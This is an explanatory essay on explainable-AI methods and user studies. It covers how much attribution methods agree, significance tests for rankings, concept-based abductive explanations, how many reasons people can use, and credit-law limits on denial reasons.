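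One study applied six explanation methods to several models. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. Two methods that scored whole regions of an image agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

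Some of these measures need a comparison with chance. With seven features, any two lists of five share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 for the defendants would therefore be no better than chance, while the same figure for 11 words in a long article would be far above it. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) describes a similar effect in text, where agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence. Choosing k to suit each explanation's scores reduced the disagreement, particularly for two of the methods.

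In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

As the loan example shows, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also names the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation. I am therefore wary of the solution in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Agreement would spare users a confusing choice, but the methods can agree on an order that doesn't answer the user's question.

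### Is the order reliable?

The same method can also give different results each time it is run. Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 features requires about a million sets of features, so tools use a random sample of those sets, and a second run may put the features in a different order. TCAV scores also vary, because each set of random images gives a slightly different concept vector.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by training each vector many times, typically 500, and keeping a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets a score near 0.5 as a neutral influence, but a concept that counts strongly towards the class in half the images and strongly against it in the rest would also get 0.5. With 500 runs, even a score of 0.52 could pass the test, so passing shows that a concept has some connection with the class but doesn't show that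 its rank is right. Averaging over several random sets remains the standard way to make the scores more stable, according to both *α-TCAV* and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025).

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether features are ranked in the right order. Their procedure checks whether the first feature's true score is higher than that of every feature ranked below it, then repeats the check for the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. The designer sets the acceptable probability of error, α. If three features pass before the procedure stops, the order of the top three is correct with a probability of at least 1 − α.

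Suppose income scores 0.30 and savings 0.26, each from 100 random samples and with a standard error of 0.02. The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.028, so it is 1.4 standard errors. It would have to be at least 1.96 at α = 0.05, so it is too small to establish that income ranks higher. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula gives about 192 samples per feature as enough if the gap stayed the same. A gap half as large would require four times as many samples. If the true scores are equal, as they are for income and savings in the loan example, no number of samples will establish an order, and the tool should show a tie.

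Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. On German Credit, which has 20 features, they could verify a median of only one rank at α = 0.05. For over a quarter of the applicants, they couldn't verify even the top feature. A numbered list of five reasons would have been mostly guesswork for these applicants, at least with that number of samples.

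They also designed a version that keeps sampling until the top of the list is stable, concentrating on the features that are hard to separate. In one example from census data, marital status ranked first so clearly that it needed only the initial 100 samples. The total computation was similar to that of SHAP with its default settings. However, these tests address only sampling error. If the baseline is wrong for the user's question, or two features are correlated, more samples will only make the same misleading order appear more certain.

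A second procedure checks whether the right features are in the top k, but not their order. This is often easier. If three concepts score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 and the rest are below 0.10, a tool may be able to verify that these are the top three long before it can rank them. It could then list them without numbers.

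## Offering a short list for the user to choose from

A ranking puts the concepts behind a prediction in a single order, but a prediction can also have many explanations, each complete on its own. Three different explanations each guaranteed the bank's approval of the applicant with a 1 on everything. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiment with naive Bayes classifiers, the average prediction had about 29,000 explanations. Each is valid, but nobody could read them all, so a tool that lets users choose must first narrow them to a few.

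### Thousands of explanations for one image

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for abductive explanations and minimal change sets made of concepts instead of pixels. They used CLIP, which matches images with captions, to find the concepts. To get a direction for "taxi", they put the word into dozens of captions ("a photo of a taxi", "a sketch of a taxi") and averaged the captions' embeddings. They learned one linear map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's, and another map back. A concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the concept's direction. The strength can be negative, so an explanation may contain "flight (−)" as well as "taxi (+)".

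A program then erases concepts and checks whether the label changes. An abductive explanation for "car" is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the label whichever other concepts the program erases. A minimal change set is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure can change the label. The abductive explanation's guarantee is narrower than the bank's, because it covers only cases where each of the other concepts is either at its actual strength or erased.

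Canizales and colleagues compared three ways to erase a concept:

- Ortho, their own method, sets the concept's strength to zero, keeps the scores of the other concepts, and otherwise changes the embedding as little as possible.
- SpLiCE, which rewrites an image as a few weighted concepts, sets the concept's weight to zero.
- LEACE learns a transformation from training examples, after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

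Checking the guarantee in full would take far too long, because with 300 concepts and an explanation of ten, there are 2²⁹⁰ ways to erase some of the others. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original label. The bank's model behaves this way for the applicant with a 1 on everything, because each restored feature raises her score. If the assumption holds, the hardest case is erasing every concept outside the explanation, so the program needs to run the model only once.

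They tested the assumption on the explanations that applied to the most images. For each one, they restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time, and checked the label after each step. The label stayed the same in 99% of checks for the best group of images, but in only 53% for the worst, where a model had mistaken rivers for annual crops. Restoring a supposedly unnecessary concept often changed the label for those rivers, so an "abductive explanation" for them guarantees very little.

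Canizales and colleagues argue that minimal change sets don't have this problem, and they prove that the one-run check gives the right definition without monotonicity. But the proof compares a set with all its subsets, while two of their three search algorithms trim a set by removing one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, trimming can stop too early, as it can with probabilistic explanations, so some of the reported change sets may not be minimal.

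The three algorithms search in different ways:

- NaiveEnum tries every single concept, then every pair, and stops there. It doesn't extend a set that is already an explanation.
- XpEnum uses the duality between the two kinds of set. It proposes a set that hits every minimal change set it has found so far. If keeping only that set preserves the label, the program trims it to an abductive explanation. Otherwise, erasing everything else must have changed the label, so the program trims "everything else" to a new minimal change set. It stops after 250 rounds.
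- XpSatEnum pools the explanations that XpEnum found for a group of images and tries each one on every image in the group.

The groups consist of images that a model treats alike, such as all the trucks it fails to recognize. The table gives the average number of explanations per image with Ortho erasure for two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19. Abductive explanations come first, then minimal change sets:

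| Group of images | NaiveEnum | XpEnum | XpSatEnum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labeled "car" (ResNet18) | 216.2 / 3.5 | 42.5 / 8.0 | 547.7 / 1,601.7 |
| Trucks given another label (ResNet18) | 614.4 / 400.9 | 28.6 / 7.1 | 87.7 / 45.8 |
| Cats labeled "cat" (VGG19) | 167.0 / 48.1 | 62.6 / 7.1 | 713.6 / 336.8 |
| Lakes labeled "pasture" (VGG19) | 3.8 / 464.7 | 194.9 / 51.6 | 10,233.8 / 665.0 |

For the lakes, the average number of abductive explanations found ranges from about four to over 10,000, depending on the search. Each algorithm searched within limits, so these averages don't show how many explanations exist.

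### Choosing by coverage

To shorten the list, Canizales and colleagues look for a few explanations that together apply to as many images in the group as possible. Suppose a model labels twelve photographs "teapot", and a program has found four explanations:

| Explanation | Photographs it applies to | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Spout | 3 to 10 | 8 of 12 |
| Handle | 3 to 9 | 7 of 12 |
| Lid | 1 to 6 | 6 of 12 |
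| Saucer | 7 to 12 | 6 of 12 |

A tool that shows the two explanations with the widest coverage would list the spout and the handle. Together they cover only eight photographs, because the handle covers none that the spout doesn't. The greedy method instead picks the explanation that adds the most new photographs at each step. It starts with the spout, which leaves photographs 1, 2, 11 and 12 uncovered. The lid and the saucer each add two of these, so the list covers ten photographs with either one and all twelve with both.

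The greedy list isn't always the best. Here the lid and the saucer would have covered everything without the spout. Finding the best list of a given length is NP-hard, but the greedy method is fast and always covers at least 63% as many cases as the best list.

In each of the four groups in the table of counts, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. For the cars, "flight (−)" alone was an abductive explanation for 88% of the images, and "taxi (+)" alone for 86%. When Canizales and colleagues randomly split a group in half, the most common explanations were usually stable across the two halves. An engineer could therefore read roughly five explanations for a whole group instead of hundreds or thousands.

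Explanations with one or two concepts had wider coverage than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for long explanations is unnecessary. But part of the difference in coverage arises because many more long explanations are possible. A vocabulary of 300 concepts allows 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and triples that differ by one concept count as different explanations, so longer explanations have many more ways to differ between images. NaiveEnum also checks every individual concept and every pair for each image, while no algorithm searches longer sets as thoroughly.

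"Every image" here means every image whose label changed when the program erased the whole vocabulary, since no set of concepts could explain the others. The study dropped SpLiCE for VGG19 because SpLiCE's rewriting often changed the label before the program had erased anything. It limited each search to ten hours.

The erasure method strongly affects what a user would see. With LEACE, the most common minimal change set for the cars was "wheel (+), barrier (−)", which applied to 89% of them. With Ortho, the most common set had six concepts, including "hunter (−)" and "farm (−)", and applied to 19%.

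An explanation can cover most images of a class and still make little sense. For satellite images of annual crops, the top five explanations of CLIP's own predictions included "fairy (+)" and "coal (+)". For VGG19, "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each enough to explain at least 86% of the crop images. The model may really depend on something odd in these images, or the linear map to CLIP may attach the wrong word to an ordinary pattern. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the map is the cause for VGG19. To measure how often such concepts appear, they used another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to identify which concepts were relevant to each class, and found that many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. They report no test of whether people can use the lists.

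An experiment with edited photographs suggests one way people could misread change sets. Canizales and colleagues took sets such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, and used an image generator to remove those things from the picture. The models still gave 96% of the edited images their original label. The embeddings still contained the erased concepts, apparently because the models inferred them from the rest of the scene. Someone who reads that "sea" and "freight" could change the label would probably expect it to change when the sea disappears.

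### Lists for a single decision

Ordering explanations by coverage suits an engineer who wants to know how a model treats a whole group. Jane only needs to understand her own refusal, and an explanation that applies to most refused applicants may miss what was unusual about her. Miller found that people tend to cite unusual causes, but a greedy list puts explanations with rare concepts last.

For a single decision, a tool can choose explanations that differ from each other. Diverse counterfactuals apply this to advice by favoring sets of changes that have little in common, so an applicant who can't raise her income has another option. The bank's approved applicant has four minimal change sets. The only two that share no feature are {payment history, address} and {income, savings}, so they make the most varied pair. But selecting for difference can also favor a far-fetched option because nothing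 else resembles it.

*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding varied explanations can also be computationally hard. The paper studies logical abduction, in which a program uses rules to find facts that would account for an observation. Deciding whether two sufficiently different explanations exist is NP-hard even when every rule has the simple form "if x, then y".

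Another approach is to find a few explanations that together represent all the rest. In *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two explanations by counting the elements that appear in only one of them. A list is k-representative if every valid explanation is within distance k of an explanation on the list.

In their example, a patient has a high fever. A weakened immune system leads to a fever when it occurs with a bacterial infection, a viral infection or severe environmental stress, and the patient can't have both infections. The fever therefore has three minimal explanations, plus two that add stress to an infection. "Weakened immune system and stress" is within distance 2 of all the others, so it is 2-representative on its own. "Weakened immune system and bacterial infection" isn't, because its distance from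 the explanation with a viral infection and stress is 3.

A doctor would get little from a list with only the first of these. Replacing "stress" with "bacterial infection" counts as a distance of 2, but the patient would need a different treatment. A useful distance must reflect which differences matter to the user. Even checking whether a list is representative is very hard in general, roughly as hard as finding a minimum-size abductive explanation for a neural network.

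Users can choose between facets instead of whole explanations. A facet is an element that belongs to some minimal explanations but not all of them. In the 2025 paper, Schmidt and colleagues describe a sailor who finds nobody out for the usual Wednesday race. Given that it is Wednesday, either calm winds or a storm would explain this. "Wednesday" is in both minimal explanations, so asking about it wouldn't help the sailor choose between them. "Calm" and "storm" are the facets, and the sailor only has to find out which is true.

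A tool could use facets to let a user explore explanations without reading the full list, by asking for an element or ruling it out. The approved applicant has three abductive explanations: {payment history, income}, {payment history, savings} and {income, savings, address}. No feature is in all three, so every feature is a facet. If she asks for explanations that include her address, only the third remains. If she asks for ones that include her payment history, two remain, and the tool can offer her income or savings next.

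The program may not need to compute the full list either. Schmidt and colleagues show that deciding whether an element is a facet is often not much harder than deciding whether any explanation exists, though sometimes it is. Counting or listing all the explanations can be much harder.

### Learning what users consider relevant

Choosing from a list and answering questions both take time. A tool can instead collect a user's preferences once and apply them to later predictions. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative. A classifier labeled each review and highlighted the ten words that had contributed most to the label.

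The first study had 118 participants. One group saw the original highlights. The other two groups first responded to ten sample reviews, either by writing down the words they considered important or by saying whether they agreed with the highlighted ones. A small model then learned from each person's responses to predict which words in new reviews that person would consider relevant. The tool turned the other highlights gray, so participants could still see that the classifier had used those words.

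People who gave their opinions found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the work more mentally demanding. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly. All participants judged the same 20 reviews, and two of these accounted for many of the mistakes.

The second study had 161 participants and replaced personal preferences with the majority opinion of people from the first study. Some participants saw randomly chosen reviews, half of which the classifier had judged incorrectly:

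| Result with random reviews | Original highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. But with the original 20 reviews, the selected highlights again brought no significant improvement. The evidence for a gain therefore comes from one comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

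Participants in the second study also had no personal choice, since they all got the same panel's preferences. They felt they understood the AI better but didn't find it more useful. Lai and colleagues conclude that people in the first study found the AI more useful because they gave their own input. The people who gave input had also practiced on ten more reviews than the comparison group, which may have contributed.

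The selected highlights probably helped because the panel knew how to read a movie review. When the classifier was wrong, turning words gray raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The highlights became better evidence about the review, but they gave less emphasis to what the classifier had used. Participants rated their own understanding of the classifier, so the higher ratings don't show that they understood it better.

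A profile also needs to match the user's purpose. Lai and colleagues distinguish relevance from abnormality (what the user would find surprising) and changeability (what the user can change). An engineer checking whether a model relies on saucers to recognize teapots needs to see the abnormal concepts. If her profile lists spouts as relevant and saucers as irrelevant, the tool will play down the concept she is looking for. A refused applicant may want reasons she can act on, but if she suspects discrimination, she may care most about her age, which she can't change.

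### Should users choose?

The reason to let Jane choose is that a program can calculate relevance to the model, but it can't determine what she wants to find out unless she tells it. A panel can't fully replace her because people disagree. In Ahn and colleagues' study, some participants liked comparisons with other people, while others objected to them.

But users may not know what to ask for. In Lai and colleagues' first study, people who wrote down important words gave about 11 different words on average, compared with 52 for those who responded to highlights. None of the ten words the first group chose most often signaled a negative review, and the tool then grayed out useful words such as "best" and "like". People with more time or expertise may also give better input and so get better explanations. Showing people some candidates first therefore seems better than starting with an empty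 box.

A more serious worry is that users will pick the explanation that fits what they already believe. Suppose a loan officer believes that income matters most. If the tool offers him {payment history, income} and {payment history, savings} as explanations of an approval, he can choose the first and feel confirmed. Either set guarantees the approval, so his choice is correct, but he would be wrong to conclude that savings didn't matter. The tool could make this mistake less likely by stating next to his choice that the approval has three explanations and that savings appears in two of them.

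Personal preferences can also hide what a user doesn't expect. Most people can judge a movie review, so their intuitions helped expose the classifier's mistakes. Lai and colleagues doubt that intuitions would help in the same way on tasks people know little about. If a medical model used a real warning sign that doctors don't yet recognize, a filter trained on doctors' opinions might gray it out. Showing the model's own ranking beside the selected version would at least let doctors notice the difference.

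The provider has its own reasons to prefer some explanations. Suppose three explanations each guarantee Jane's refusal: missed payments with low income, missed payments with small savings, and low income with age. The bank could offer her only the first two. Both are true, and she might feel well served by having a choice, but she wouldn't learn that her age could be part of the explanation. With thousands of valid explanations and a list of only five, a provider could easily leave out every embarrassing one.

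Showing only one explanation wouldn't solve this, because it gives the provider at least as much freedom. A regulator could instead require a fixed selection rule, such as greedy coverage, and rerun it to check the list. But a rule that favors common explanations might still omit age, so Jane should also be able to ask whether age belongs to any minimal explanation, including those the bank didn't show her. A program may be able to answer that without listing them all. If the bank's tool has a concept for "retired" but none for "age", "no" can be a true answer, so whoever checks the list needs to check the tool's vocabulary too.

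## How many reasons people can use

A bank can follow a fair selection rule and still give Jane too many reasons or too few. How many she can use depends on what she wants to do with them. A longer list takes more time to read, but it may help her answer questions about the decision, leave her more satisfied, or make her trust the bank's system more. Researchers have measured all of these outcomes, and a change in length that improves one doesn't always improve the others.

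### Speed

The most detailed measurements come from two papers by the same research group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). To keep participants from relying on what they already knew, the researchers invented a program that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. Each question gave a few facts about an alien and a set of if-then rules as the explanation. In the 2018 study, participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the 2019 study, they also worked out recommendations themselves and decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

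The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary length and wording separately. Some explanations introduced new concepts, which the papers call cognitive chunks. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines would then use the word "windy". The table gives the estimated extra seconds per answer, first for meals and then for medicines:

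| Change to the explanation | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Naming new concepts instead of writing them out each time | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the same facts | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

By the 2019 estimates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. Lage and colleagues round these to 10 and 20 seconds. In the 2018 experiments, the same increase in lines added 26 to 30 seconds, so a designer shouldn't treat the seconds per line as a constant. What the experiments agree on is that a new concept costs more time than a new line. (The text of the 2019 paper says that length had a statistically significant effect only for meals. Its table gives much smaller p-values for medicines, so the text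 has probably swapped the two.)

People were faster when the rules repeated "checking the news or coughing" than when they had to look up what "windy" meant, although the researchers had expected names to help. This counts against shortening an explanation by inventing a term such as "favorable profile". However, each named concept in the 2019 experiments appeared only twice in the rules after its definition, so readers had little chance to recover the time they spent learning it.

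### Accuracy

Longer explanations had much less effect on accuracy. None of the changes to the explanations affected it significantly in 2019. In 2018, only two of ten effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both involved medicines, where extra lines led to more mistakes and new concepts led to fewer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully.

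The design of the experiments partly explains this result. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no short time limit, so people could take longer instead of making mistakes. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited in 2019. The results therefore describe careful readers who had plenty of time. Someone skimming a letter from the bank might make the mistakes that these participants avoided. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer.

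Taking longer doesn't necessarily make people more accurate either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 study of people checking facts with AI assistance, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10 overall. The paper calls the correlation weak in every condition, but it was a fairly strong −0.54 among people who got only an AI explanation. Slower people in that group tended to do worse, perhaps because they found the claims difficult.

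Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested lists of concepts directly in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. One of the paper's examples lists 37 concepts, from "bed" (weight +4.2) to "flower" (weight −0.1), to explain why a model labeled a photograph "bedroom".

Of the study's 125 participants, those given concept-based explanations saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they could see. A program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible labels. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's label the highest total, so any wrong result came from the participants' ticks. A comparison group instead saw example photographs for each label and guessed which label the model had chosen.

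| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of visible concepts recognized | Model's label identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

People overlooked more concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have started to skim. They took nearly three times as long in total with 32 concepts as with 8, but they identified the model's label about as often with the longer lists as with the short one.

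Nobody in the experiment had to recognize concepts from a list longer than 32, so it doesn't show that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, the upper bound given in the paper's abstract. There was also no sharp drop in recognition at 32. Recognition fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts, and by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32.

The limit comes mainly from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation would get right with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, then chose the trade-off they liked best. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. The researchers chose which sizes to test, and 8, 16 and 32 were not points where people started to fail, so the study doesn't establish any of them as the number of concepts people can handle.

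### Understanding the whole system

The tasks so far each involved a single answer. People who want to correct or control a system need to know how it works in general, and a short explanation may leave out too much. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. They distinguished soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, from completeness, which is how much of the system it describes.

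The fullest version described the actual method, a vote among 100 decision trees. It also included how certain the program was, an overview of the whole process, and all 15 listeners whose tastes the program had used. The other versions left out some of this information or replaced the 100 trees with something simpler. The simplest replacement was a single tree that used one feature.

Each participant's score was the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones. People with the fullest version got three of the top four scores, and most of those with the middle version were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the middle version to do best. Only people with the fullest version correctly described how the program chose songs. Participants found very oversimplified explanations more mentally demanding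 and lost trust in them.

With about four people per version, these results could easily reflect who happened to be in each group. A researcher also asked participants about every song, which gave them a reason to read the explanations. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people who couldn't control a system had very little interest in explanations of any kind. Jane, who can't adjust the bank's model, may be more like them. Even so, Kulesza and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the shortest explanation is the easiest to understand.

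### Satisfaction

Participants in the alien experiments disliked long explanations. In 2018, their ratings fell by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for each extra line. Lage and colleagues note that this may be because they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

When people judge an explanation without having to use it, they often want more reasons. Ahn and colleagues' participants preferred the style that listed all the causes. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*. They used a more precise method, conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between products with different properties and estimates how much each property matters. Their participants chose between pairs of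 explanations, one with three features and one with six, which could also differ in format and in how specific their features were.

In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of targeted advertisements and loan refusals, and in both cases preferred those with six features. The estimates imply that an average participant would choose the longer of two explanations that differed only in length about 72% of the time for loan refusals and 66% for advertisements.

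The second study had 960 participants and separated approvals from refusals, and laptop loans from mortgages. People again preferred six features, though the difference wasn't significant for refused laptop loans. Since the study tested only two lengths, it can't show where the preference for more features ends. Participants also chose on behalf of a fictional customer, and the study didn't measure whether six features improved their understanding.

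In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model, each with one, two or three features (*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*). Some explanations listed the most important features, and others were counterfactuals. A more complicated kind added an "even if" clause about a change that would make no difference, such as "even if the loan were smaller, the risk would still be high".

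People rated explanations with one feature as detailed enough about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. But they found explanations with two features slightly easier to understand than those with three. The "even if" explanations seemed detailed enough to more people than the other kinds did, but became harder to understand as features were added. For plain lists of reasons, understanding improved with every added feature.

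Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is best. This is a narrow result, because their most complex explanation had only three features and one extra clause. An "even if" clause also adds a different kind of information, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. (The paper's percentages for understanding are higher when it groups the ratings by number of features than when it groups the same ratings by type, so they are best read as approximate.)

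The number of causes in an explanation may matter less than whether they fit together. People's satisfaction with a generated explanation can depend on how coherent its causes are and on whether they are the kind of cause that matters in the situation. For example, low income, small savings and high card balances all concern money, so an explanation that lists these three might seem shorter than one that lists three unrelated reasons.

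A designer can also show a short explanation first and let people ask for more. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries of a system's training data with detailed accounts of it. People who saw all the detail at once didn't consistently write better critiques than those who saw a summary. People who could open the detail in steps took in much more of it and reported about as much mental effort as the summary groups. Participants still found the summaries more comfortable, so a designer who relied only on their ratings would have left the detail out.

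### Warranted trust

Trust in a system is warranted if people trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. An explanation that raises trust equally in both cases makes people more confident but no better at telling when the system is right.

Length can have this effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people and three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers selected questions so that each model's accuracy was between 50% and 63%, and varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded.

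Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate, and they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People did this better when the explanation opened with words that matched the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

Short explanations can mislead people too. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who weren't sure they could solve a problem were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a succinct explanation of its provenance. Arguments both for and against the answer reduced this false trust. By contrast, Lage and colleagues report that in Bussone and colleagues' study of clinical software, very detailed explanations led people to rely on the software too much. Short or missing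 explanations prevented this but reduced trust. I suspect content explains the difference better than length, because a one-sided explanation of any length gives readers little reason to doubt the answer.

Explanations can raise people's confidence a lot while hardly changing their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 700 questions. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show the effect of length. Its results still show why designers can't use people's confidence to measure their understanding.

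Trust also depends on features of an explanation other than its length. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked people which of two AI responses they trusted more. Naming sources had the strongest effect, but only for factual or technical questions, and the participants' choices didn't always match the quality of the responses. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people took 5 to 36 minutes to finish a study of AI-written explanations. Their completion times didn't correlate significantly with how well they felt they understood the model (r = −0.08) or how much they trusted it (r = −0.09).

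### Four reasons in American credit law

American credit law limited the number of reasons well before most of these experiments. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person who receives their credit score must also receive the key factors that lowered it. The Act allows at most four factors and requires them to be listed in order of their effect on the score. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must give the same information.

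The limit has one exception. If the number of inquiries (requests to see someone's credit report, usually from lenders) is a key factor, the disclosure must include it, even if it becomes a fifth reason.

For the lender's own decision, a separate rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. It sets no maximum, but an official comment says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In *aan how many denial reasons*, an online discussion among bankers, one contributor complains that colleagues misread this advice as a limit and argues that lenders should disclose all the primary reasons.

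Lenders have an incentive to read it that way. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement I to Part 202* (2003) explains that the Act protects lenders from civil liability if they follow an official interpretation in good faith. A cautious lender may therefore give no more than four reasons.

Regulation B now has two versions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* applies to most lenders, and the Federal Reserve Board's version covers those outside the Bureau's authority, mainly car dealers. The Board's version was still in the federal code on July 17, 2026, according to the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003).

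The comment gives no evidence for choosing four. Ramon and colleagues' participants preferred six features to three for most loan decisions, which suggests that many applicants would tolerate a longer list. But people can prefer a list they can't use, so neither the comment nor this preference shows how many reasons would help Jane.

### Turning a score into four reasons

Regulation B also lets the lender decide how to choose the reasons. The official comments describe two acceptable methods for a scoring system that gives points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

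Suppose Jane's bank requires 240 points and she has 165:

| Factor | Jane | Average of all applicants | Jane's shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Jane's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 62 | 42 | 50 | 30 |
| Income | 25 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Savings | 18 | 38 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| Card balances | 30 | 46 | 16 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
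| Recent inquiries | 22 | 30 | 8 | 27 | 5 |
| Years at address | 40 | 28 | −12 | 30 | −10 |
| **Total** | **165** | **279** | **114** | **247** | **82** |

If the bank compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, its letter lists missed payments, income, savings and card balances, in that order. If it uses the average of those who just passed, time in current job replaces savings. The model and the decision are the same in both cases, and the official comments allow either list. The average is again a hidden foil, because the letter doesn't have to state which one the bank used.

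The choice of method affects the answer Jane gets to her question about her age and retirement. American lenders aren't allowed to count an age of 62 or over against an applicant, so her age shouldn't have lowered her score. Her retirement did lower it, because she gets few points for time in a current job. The first method ranks this factor fifth, one point behind card balances, so she isn't told about it.

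The first list covers 103 of the 126 points that Jane lost on individual factors, or 82%. That is a reasonable summary, but she can't tell from it that missed payments lost her more than twice as many points as card balances, or that her years at the same address helped her. The official comments don't require the bank to say how a factor counted against her, so it can write "income" instead of "income too low".

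Jane also can't tell from the list what would have changed the decision. If she had matched the average applicant on missed payments and income, the top two reasons, she would have had 232 points and the bank would still have refused her.

The exception for inquiries could also lead a lender to report a smaller factor and omit a larger one. If these were the key factors behind a credit score, and inquiries counted as one of them, the lender would have to add inquiries as a fifth reason. Jane would then learn about inquiries, which lowered her score by 8 points, but not about her time in a job, which lowered it by 15.

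This example is easy because the model just adds the points. For a model whose factors interact, the bank would first have to choose a scoring rule.

### Concise information in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organization responsible must provide this information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons to give.

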